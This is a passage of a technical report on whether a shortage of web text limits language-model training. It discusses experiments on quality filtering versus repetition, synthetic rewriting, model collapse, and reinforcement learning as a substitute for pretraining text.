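| 3,000 trillion | 790 epochs | 96 epochs | 13 epochs |

The largest disclosed runs use 30 to 40 trillion tokens, so most developers are still near the top row. In lower rows, repeating the filtered text should eventually cancel the benefit of its higher quality, though researchers disagree about how soon.

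### A filter that stopped helping

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off on CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Their pool had 128 million captioned pictures from the web. One filter, modelled on the popular LAION dataset, kept the roughly 10% whose captions best fitted the pictures.

When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, filtering the data raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Past 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its images about 35 times.

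The best filtering threshold changed in the same way. With 32 million training samples, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order reversed.

To explain this, the team fitted a curve to the error y after n samples, y = an^b + d, where a more negative b means faster learning. For the best tenth of the pairs b was −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth it was −0.10. They assumed that b shrinks with each repeat:

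b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. If τ were 4, the best pairs would start at −0.18 and fall to −0.09 after four repeats, so a first look at the weaker pairs would then teach the model more. In the fitted curves, the best tenth did fall behind the fourth-best after about four epochs.

The crossover at 35 epochs is a poor guide to language models. CLIP training compares each picture with the captions of other pictures, so a pool ten times as large allows a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues point out that the crossover might therefore come much later with a larger pool, even for CLIP.

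### Ten epochs of filtered text against one of a larger set

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, and the result favoured filtering. They trained one model on ten passes through DCLM-Baseline and another on one pass through the RefinedWeb-style set it was filtered from, which is ten times as large, so both models trained on the same number of tokens.

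The filtered text won at every compute budget they tried, as long as they raised weight decay, the setting that limits memorisation. In the largest test, they trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. The table gives that model's score on CORE, the DCLM team's average over 22 tasks, after training on DCLM-Baseline.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
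| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling weight decay recovered more than half of what ten epochs had cost.

However, the comparison stops after a single pass over the larger set, and a second pass over that set would add much more than an eleventh pass over DCLM-Baseline. Fang and colleagues say that when data is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over the RefinedWeb text would probably work better. Their experiments also show that the filtered text can usefully be repeated more times when a small model trains for a long time than when a large model trains briefly.

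### The raw crawl against five filters

Mohri and colleagues kept training past that point and compared the filters with the raw crawl itself. They lacked the compute to train on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each as a miniature crawl. A filter keeps about the same fraction of a sample as it does of the full pool. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, varied the length of training, and tuned weight decay for every run.

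On the smallest pool they tested five filters. Three are single rules from the RefinedWeb pipeline.

| Filter | Retention rate | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
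| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The raw pool was the worst choice with little compute, but with enough compute it beat all five filters for models with 330 million parameters or more. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool. When the smallest model was trained on the raw pool, its loss was still falling after 100 billion tokens, but it didn't look likely to catch up with any filter except DCLM-Baseline.

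DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it had only 14 million tokens, too few for a large model to learn much from. The team therefore increased it to 100 million, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. Large enough models still did better on the raw pool, given enough training.

The team then compared the raw text with RefinedWeb's rules on larger pools. For each pool, they looked for the point at which a model trained on raw text beat the best loss that the same model reached on the filtered text at any length of training. These are the approximate results for a billion-parameter model, with the compute worked out from the number of epochs:

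| Pool | Epochs of raw text needed | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

With a pool of text 15 times as large, the raw crawl needed about 150 times as much training to overtake the filtered text. Larger models reached that point after fewer epochs. An 80-million-parameter model reached it on the smallest pool but apparently never would on the largest. A developer who tested filters only on small models would therefore conclude that filtering always helps.

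These results use the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbook-style writing. Training on the raw pool gave lower loss than training on filtered text, even though all three collections are much cleaner than the raw pool. The raw pool also gave lower loss than its own English-only subset, although the test text is in English. The model therefore gained something from the 72% of tokens that the language filter rejects, whether from other languages or from English pages that the filter misjudged.

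Loss is still a questionable measure, since quality classifiers can improve a model's benchmark scores while making it worse at predicting text. Mohri and colleagues also tested the models on ARC-Easy, Social IQA and PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. The trends were roughly the same as for loss but much noisier. None of the three tests requires much specialised knowledge, and MMLU, on which DCLM's classifier gives its largest gains, was too hard for models trained on so little text.

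### Adding junk on purpose

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, the team added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they generated 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words on each page.

Both kinds of junk made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The harm shrank as models grew, and larger models trained with random strings came close to the loss they reached without junk. Adding random strings equal to 20% of the pool helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

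The shuffled pages clearly helped larger models. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, even when it trained on several times as many shuffled pages as ordinary ones. The exception was the most extreme mixture, with eight times as much shuffled as ordinary text, but its loss was still falling at 100 billion tokens.

Shuffled pages still contain some information, however. If a page says that the capital of France is Paris, the words "France", "capital" and "Paris" still occur together after shuffling. The pages were also new to the model, while the ordinary pool repeated many times. The result therefore shows that a large model can learn from badly damaged text once it has little else to learn from. The random strings are a better test of harm, and the model usually did no better with them than without them.

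### Why bad text might do little harm

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts that don't interfere with those it uses for good text. A small model has no capacity to spare, so good and bad text compete for the same parts.

They prove this for a much simpler model, a linear one that can represent only r separate patterns. If the patterns occur in inputs that don't overlap, the best such model has an extra error of

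σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

where ρ is the number of patterns in the data and σ² measures how much each one matters, from the largest to the smallest. A pattern matters more if it is common. Suppose spam has a σ² of 9, news 4 and recipes 1. A model with room for three patterns learns them all. A model with room for two learns spam and news, and its extra error is 1 because it knows nothing about recipes. Removing the spam would make room for recipes in the small model but wouldn't help the large one.

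The proof assumes unlimited data, so it can explain why bad text stops doing harm but not why the raw pool wins. The raw pool presumably wins because it contains useful text that the filters discard along with the junk.

The models trained on shuffled pages behaved as this explanation predicts. A model predicts the first token of a page without any text from that page to indicate whether it is shuffled, so it can't yet treat the page differently. A model trained with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text lost its advantage on the first token, although it did better over the page as a whole.

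False statements that look reliable are an exception, because nothing in the text tells the model to treat them separately. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that it is. The team describes this with a formula in which the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training examples. A filter then helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose eight pages say Paris and two say Copenhagen:

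| Filter | Pages kept with "Paris" | Pages kept with "Copenhagen" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Removes more of the wrong pages | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Removes only right pages | 4 | 2 | 67% |

This exception does little to justify the usual quality classifiers, which score text mostly on style and topic and can rate unreliable news as highly as reliable news. A filter would have to check facts to make much difference here.

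Outright falsehoods also seem fairly rare. The team searched the crawl for pages containing keywords from MMLU questions in astronomy, college biology, medical genetics and world religions, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In every subject, supporting pages were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones. Astronomy averaged 2.03 supporting pages per question and 0.14 contradicting ones. But a search about vaccines or elections might have found many more false pages.

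### When might the whole crawl win?

Mohri and colleagues used the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for the full 240-trillion-token pool to beat the part that RefinedWeb's rules keep. Many combinations of model size and training length could reach that point, so they extrapolated twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, similar to DeepSeek-V4, and once assuming four epochs. Both estimates were near 10^30 operations.

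The two estimates describe very different training runs. Compute is about 6ND for N parameters and D training tokens. With 600 tokens per parameter, D is 600N, so

10^30 = 3,600 × N², which gives N ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

With four epochs, D is 4 × 240 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^14, so

N = 10^30 / (6 × 9.6 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
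| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 | 600 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 | 5.5 |

These don't contradict each other, because larger models need fewer epochs to cross over. But the close agreement between the estimates adds little confidence, since both rely on the same fitted crossing points. Neither run is attractive. The smaller model would go through the crawl 42 times, and the late epochs would add very little. The larger one would have about 100 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all active for every token, and would be extremely expensive to use.

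The extrapolation also extends far beyond the experiments. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest pool tested, and 10^30 operations is more than a billion times the compute at which the billion-parameter model crossed over on that tested pool. The fitted lines are very straight, but they pass through only a few model sizes, and some of the crossing points used to fit them are themselves extrapolated from unfinished loss curves. A small error in the slope could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

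If the estimate is right, the crossover is still years away. Mohri and colleagues put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 operations and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. At fourfold growth a year, runs would reach 10^30 in late 2031. But the calculation compares the raw crawl with only one filter, and a looser one that removed just the worst pages might beat both even at that scale.

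Developers still filter their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a pool of 245 billion web pages, reduced to 97 billion by removing exact duplicates. The team sorted the remaining pages into mathematics, code, science, English and other languages, and filtered each group with its own rules and classifiers. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four epochs on 570 billion high-quality tokens from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Their developers chose this over a single pass through a larger, lower-quality collection.

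### What the small pools leave out

A small sample of the crawl contains a lower share of duplicates than the whole crawl. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of the documents in a small version of DCLM-Baseline were near-copies of others, compared with 83% in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. Four passes over the full pool would therefore repeat much of its text far more than four times.

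Mohri and colleagues also shuffled all the text together instead of keeping the best for the end of training, and they added no synthetic text or instruction tuning. Synthetic text could delay the crossover by adding good tokens to the filtered set, or even prevent it if low-quality text helps mainly by discouraging memorisation. Their pool dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the AI-written text now spreading on the web.

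All their models were dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, whereas many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that mixtures of experts overfit sooner. With 80 million active parameters, dense models could train on text repeated eight times with little damage, but the performance of mixtures of experts began to degrade at four repeats. At 32 repeats, the mixtures of experts did worse than the dense models, although they did clearly better when no text was repeated. The damage depended on the total number of parameters and not just the active ones.

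The same team compared raw text from DCLM-Pool with filtered text from DCLM-Baseline. When the number of repeats was equal, the more heavily filtered text always gave a lower loss. But 1.6 billion raw tokens, each used once, beat 50 million filtered tokens used 32 times. These separate experiments support the main finding of Mohri and colleagues, though only at a small scale and against a very strict filter. Jha and colleagues expect a moderately strict filter to beat both.

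Mixtures of experts could make the crossover come earlier or later. Repeating data hurts them more than it hurts dense models, which would worsen results both from a small filtered set and from a run that went through the raw crawl 42 times. Stronger protection against overfitting helps in both cases. With enough dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, mixtures of experts beat dense models again even at 64 repeats.

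A medium filter also worked best in other experiments. Sedova and colleagues scored web pages with DCLM's classifier and mixed repeated copies of the top-scoring pages with unrepeated ordinary web text. Repeating the top 5% of pages worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% was better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. They measured loss on the classifier's own reference set, which should, if anything, give the strictest filter an advantage.

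Repetition explains why the best filter became looser in that experiment. It is less clear whether larger runs need looser filters when no text is repeated. The BETR team's curves suggested they do, but Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend with a quality classifier once they allowed for noise. They suspect the BETR result depends on extrapolation.

### Repeating better text more often

An ordinary filter either keeps a document or drops it. A developer can instead include several copies of the best documents, one copy of average ones and none of the worst, which allows for mixtures between a strictly filtered set and the raw crawl.

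*Olmo 3* describes a method of this kind. The team sorted 8 trillion tokens of web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 groups by classifier score. For each topic they then chose a curve that sets the number of copies for every group, with a maximum of seven. One of their examples drops the bottom 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times. Here is a simplified version for a topic with 100 billion tokens, with invented values for the middle groups:

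| Part of the topic | Tokens available | Copies | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Next 35% | 35 billion | 1 | 35 billion |
| Next 20% | 20 billion | 3 | 60 billion |
| Top 5% | 5 billion | 7 | 35 billion |
| Total | 100 billion | – | 130 billion |

The team reports that grading works better than a plain filter when text is scarce. In one test they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, so a plain filter would take the top quarter once. They did better with several copies of the top 5% and single copies of the next-best text. The extra copies leave room for fewer different documents than the plain filter would include, so grading can be stricter than filtering as well as looser.

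Fang and colleagues tested when the extra copies help. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, chosen either from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline or from a 280-billion-token sample of it. The sample kept the original's duplicates, so training equally on every distinct document in it would mean using each about three times.

| Copies | CORE, plentiful text | MMLU, plentiful text | CORE, scarce text | MMLU, scarce text |
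|---|---|---|---|---|
| As few as possible | 46.1 | 46.0 | 40.4 | 28.3 |
| Four or five of each of the best documents | 44.6 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| More for better documents, up to four or five | 46.0 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 30.4 |

Extra copies did not help when text was plentiful. When text was scarce, the graded approach scored highest on CORE, but by less than a point, and the MMLU scores are too close to guessing to add much evidence.

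In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the best number of times to repeat text. They ranked 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text by quality and trained 27 models on different mixtures. They then fitted a formula in which better text carries more information per token but each repeat adds less. The formula predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 1%. They measured this loss on answers to benchmark questions, not on held-out text.

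The table shows the formula's results for a pool of 500 billion tokens. The numbers of copies follow from the team's listed shares of training tokens.

| Model and training tokens | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% | Bottom 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 9.1 copies | 0.9 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 6.6 copies | 1.8 | Almost none | Almost none |
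| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 15.8 copies | 5.2 | 2.1 | Almost none |

The larger model should repeat the best text less, and longer training should draw on more of the pool. Yet even the longest run leaves out more than half of a pool that had already been cleaned, so it is still far from training on the raw crawl. The 7-billion-parameter recipes are predictions that the team didn't test, but they did train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on its recommended mixture, which beat the standard mixtures they compared it with. They also required each group to get at least as large a share of the training tokens as the group below it. In several recipes the top two groups get almost equal shares, so without this rule the formula might have repeated the top 5% less.

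The right number of copies also depends on the kind of text and, to a lesser extent, the size of the model, according to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026). But Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the ranking of repetition counts changed as models grew. For a model with 520 million parameters, cutting the repeats of a mathematical collection from 16 to 8 lowered the loss and shortened training. They recommend using small models only to shortlist repetition counts, then testing the shortlist on a larger model.

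## Has a shortage of text slowed the improvement of models?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI was getting diminishing returns from more compute and data in pretraining, as Palazzolo later recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks*.

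Diminishing returns don't prove a shortage of text, because the Chinchilla law predicts them even with unlimited text. But in a 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, company researcher Alex Paino said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5 was much more limited by some kinds of data.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI released figures in November 2026 that allow a partial test. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the most recent models. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, so these figures correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and at least 45%.

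*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses the record of 13 models' loss on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. It fits two straight lines to the record. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first, which runs until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year on the second. At the second rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the previous three years.

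The first line averages over a period of very uneven improvement. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take about three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

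OpenAI's base models therefore went through something like a plateau, but it ended. More text of the same kind is very unlikely to have ended it. With the Chinchilla constants, having only 15 trillion tokens of text adds about 0.08 to the loss, so even unlimited text would lower the loss by less than it has fallen since February. This comparison is rough because the constants come from different text and a different tokenizer. Still, OpenAI probably changed the model, the training method or the kind of text, not just the amount.

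### What the record can't settle

OpenAI keeps the test code out of its training data, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, so the newer models shouldn't have memorised it. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) treats the record as evidence against a plateau, but also mentions the share of code in the training mix as something developers can improve. If OpenAI raised that share, its models' loss on code would fall even if they got no better at predicting novels or news. Developers can also generate new programs and run them to check that they work, so a shortage of human prose might not affect code at all.

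OpenAI doesn't disclose how much text these models were trained on, or how much of it people wrote. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would at least distinguish gains from larger training runs from gains due to better training.

The plateau could partly come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 4% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and the loss of a model of unchanged ability would rise from 0.91 to 0.95. That rise could hide real progress after GPT-4. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog expresses doubt about this.

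gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a further explanation, unrelated to data or measurement, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the larger computers it had acquired in the meantime. gw considers this the default hypothesis, not an established fact. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

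### Better models from similar base models

While the loss of OpenAI's base models was nearly flat, its finished models improved quickly. The table gives scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Date | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
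| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 |

The best score from any developer rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which write out long solutions before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than GPT-4 but scored below o1, so OpenAI had a good reason to move compute out of pretraining whether or not it was short of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this by scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model.

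In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much models improve without a better base model. Reasoning models with downloadable weights improved over time even when base-model loss stayed the same, at 52% of the rate of the best such models (95% interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code or on web text. If it also holds for companies like OpenAI, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a complete halt in pretraining would slow progress by about half.

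### Getting more from the same text

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which limits how much text they can have used. A run of 10^26 operations spent entirely on pretraining would use 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion at 600 tokens per parameter. The larger amount is a third of Epoch AI's effective stock of text. Anthropic may well have been short of particular kinds of text, but at these ratios it could have trained such models without exhausting the web.

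"Algorithmic progress" can include better data, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts any change that reaches the same capability with less compute as algorithmic progress, and gives data filtering as an example. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of model design. They took one public model design and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different pairings of design and dataset, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, the newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer designs 3.7-fold.

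The newer datasets produced better models mainly because each token was more useful. Quantity mattered little, since the 2019 dataset already had about 9 billion tokens and a run of 10^19 operations at the Chinchilla ratio uses only 5.8 billion. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering. They also warn that much of the work on model design went into making bigger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed small size can't measure. If better data drives progress, they see a risk that developers will eventually run out of ways to improve a fixed collection unless synthetic text can extend it.

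Developers are still finding ways to train models with much less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports a method that needs less than a tenth of the compute used to train the leading open-weight base models. Such a method doesn't necessarily need less text, but training on fewer tokens is one way to reduce compute.

### Rewriting web pages

A language model can turn one web page into several by rewriting it in different styles. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite pages from C4, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, then trained models on a mixture of original and rewritten text. With this method, called WRAP, pretraining reached the same performance about three times as fast. At equal compute, perplexity on the Pile fell by more than 10% on average, and accuracy on 13 question-answering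 tasks rose by more than 2%.

ReWire, which Nguyen, Li and colleagues described in *Recycling the Web* (2025), is designed for pages that quality filters discard, whereas WRAP rewrites ordinary pages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model identifies the purpose of a poor page and writes an improved version. Adding these versions to filtered web text raised the average score on the DCLM team's 22 tasks by 1.0 points for models with 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points for models with 7 billion. Models trained on the mixture also did better than models trained on twice as much filtered web text. About 82% of the rewritten text used came from pages that a filter would have discarded.

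The rewriting takes a lot of compute. Generating a token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on that token takes 42 billion. Rewriting is a small part of the total only if the developer trains a much larger model, or many models, on the rewritten text. A smaller rewriter may be enough. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI found little benefit from using a rewriter with more than 3 billion parameters. Models reached the same accuracy up to 7.7 times as fast with BeyondWeb's data as with open web text, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb's data beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic collection. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so it had an interest in the result.

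These comparisons are mostly between rewritten text and the original, but a developer who has run out of text needs to know whether training on rewritten text works better than repeating the original. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this while developing Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the original text correctly answered 23.8% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A model trained ten times on a single rewritten version scored 27.4%, and one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions scored 28.9%.

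Rewritten text works best when mixed with ordinary web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but in long training runs, a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch gave a higher loss on many kinds of text.

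Rewriting can also help a model learn a small collection thoroughly. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues started with 265 books and articles containing 1.3 million tokens. Their program listed the people, places and ideas in each text and had GPT-4 write about how these were related, which produced 455 million tokens. They then tested Llama 3 8B on questions about the original texts without giving it access to them.

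| Further training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| The original texts | 38.2% |
| Simple paraphrases | 43.1% |
| Passages about relationships | 56.2% |

The original texts alone produced no improvement. GPT-4 may have added some knowledge, since some of the books are well known, but it answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly without the texts. Most of the gain must therefore have come from what was in the books. Rewriting makes existing facts easier to learn, but it can't add facts that neither the source nor the rewriting model contains.

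### Does training on model output cause collapse?

Every model has gaps, and a model trained on its output can inherit them. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease. If a model reproduces that frequency perfectly and a developer samples 1,000 documents from it, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none mentions the disease. A new model trained only on that sample would have no information about the disease, and neither would later models if each were trained only on the previous one's output.

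Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and continued for several generations. Perplexity on real text worsened from about 20 to 28, and late generations produced repetitive nonsense. When the team kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

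Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that nobody deletes the old text when new text appears. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. For linear regression, the two cases have simple formulas. If each generation's data replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the error is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller and smaller part of the total, and the error is at most

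1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. After ten generations, that is 10 times the original error with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation. The second figure can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their loss rose steadily when new data replaced the old but not when it accumulated.

When data accumulates, later models get more data and more training, which isn't a fair comparison if compute is fixed. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of it. The loss rose more than with full accumulation but eventually levelled off.

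A less reassuring theoretical paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), defines collapse as the point at which more data stops improving a model. By this definition, a model can be stable across generations and still have collapsed. In the paper's regression model, collapse can happen even if only 1% of the data is synthetic, because the errors in that 1% don't average out as the dataset grows.

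Accumulation is the more realistic case for developers. Old crawls still exist, people still write most web pages, and developers filter what they add. The rewriting experiments also start each synthetic page from a real one, which keeps rare topics in the data. The main danger is probably a gradual loss of variety in new text, especially text about recent events, rather than a sudden failure.

### Training on brackets and moving grids

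Some researchers have tried to replace part of the text with artificial data that has structure but no meaning. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on this data before it trains on ordinary text. One kind consists of nested brackets, such as "([()][])", and the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Another comes from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule the model has to infer. A program can produce unlimited amounts of either kind, and earlier studies found that training on such data first lowered perplexity on text by up to 8.6%.

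In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the grid experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from pre-pretraining. When they changed the random numbers that set the parameters before training, the models with and without pre-pretraining both improved. The one without it improved more and closed the gap, so the earlier gain had depended on poor initial parameters.

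The team also asked what a developer with little text should do with spare compute. They fixed the budget at 10^18 operations and the text at 100 million tokens, and used up to 10% of the compute on artificial data. Repeating the real text alone gave a lower loss than any mixture of real and artificial data. Pre-pretraining also didn't help when text was plentiful, or with an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. It lowered the loss when added to the normal training on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

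Models forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they began training on text. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the loss on text. Stern and colleagues don't rule out synthetic data in general, and their results don't apply to rewritten web pages, which contain real language and real facts.

### Reinforcement learning and paid experts

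Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but no written solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's method for its R1 models compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

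In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, trained this way without any worked solutions, had improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. This kind of training can work with very few problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it repeatedly on a single problem.

One problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, so this training must mostly have brought out abilities from pretraining. Similarly, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds of attempts at each. If that held generally, reinforcement learning would depend on pretraining text and couldn't replace it. But they tested open models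 with modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and longer training on more varied problems has since taught some models to solve problems that their base models never solved.

Reinforcement learning also gives sparse feedback. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the grade carries 0.08 bits on average. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning therefore replaces text with compute, and it works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

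Progress has been uneven, as this would suggest. It sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* when reasoning models arrived. The trend stayed the same on the fourth, which uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind.

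Developers pay people to write or judge answers when no program can check them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT in 2022, and people preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Much of the newer work needs specialists. For HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model can apply such criteria to any number of new answers, so developers can use similar lists to grade answers in reinforcement learning.

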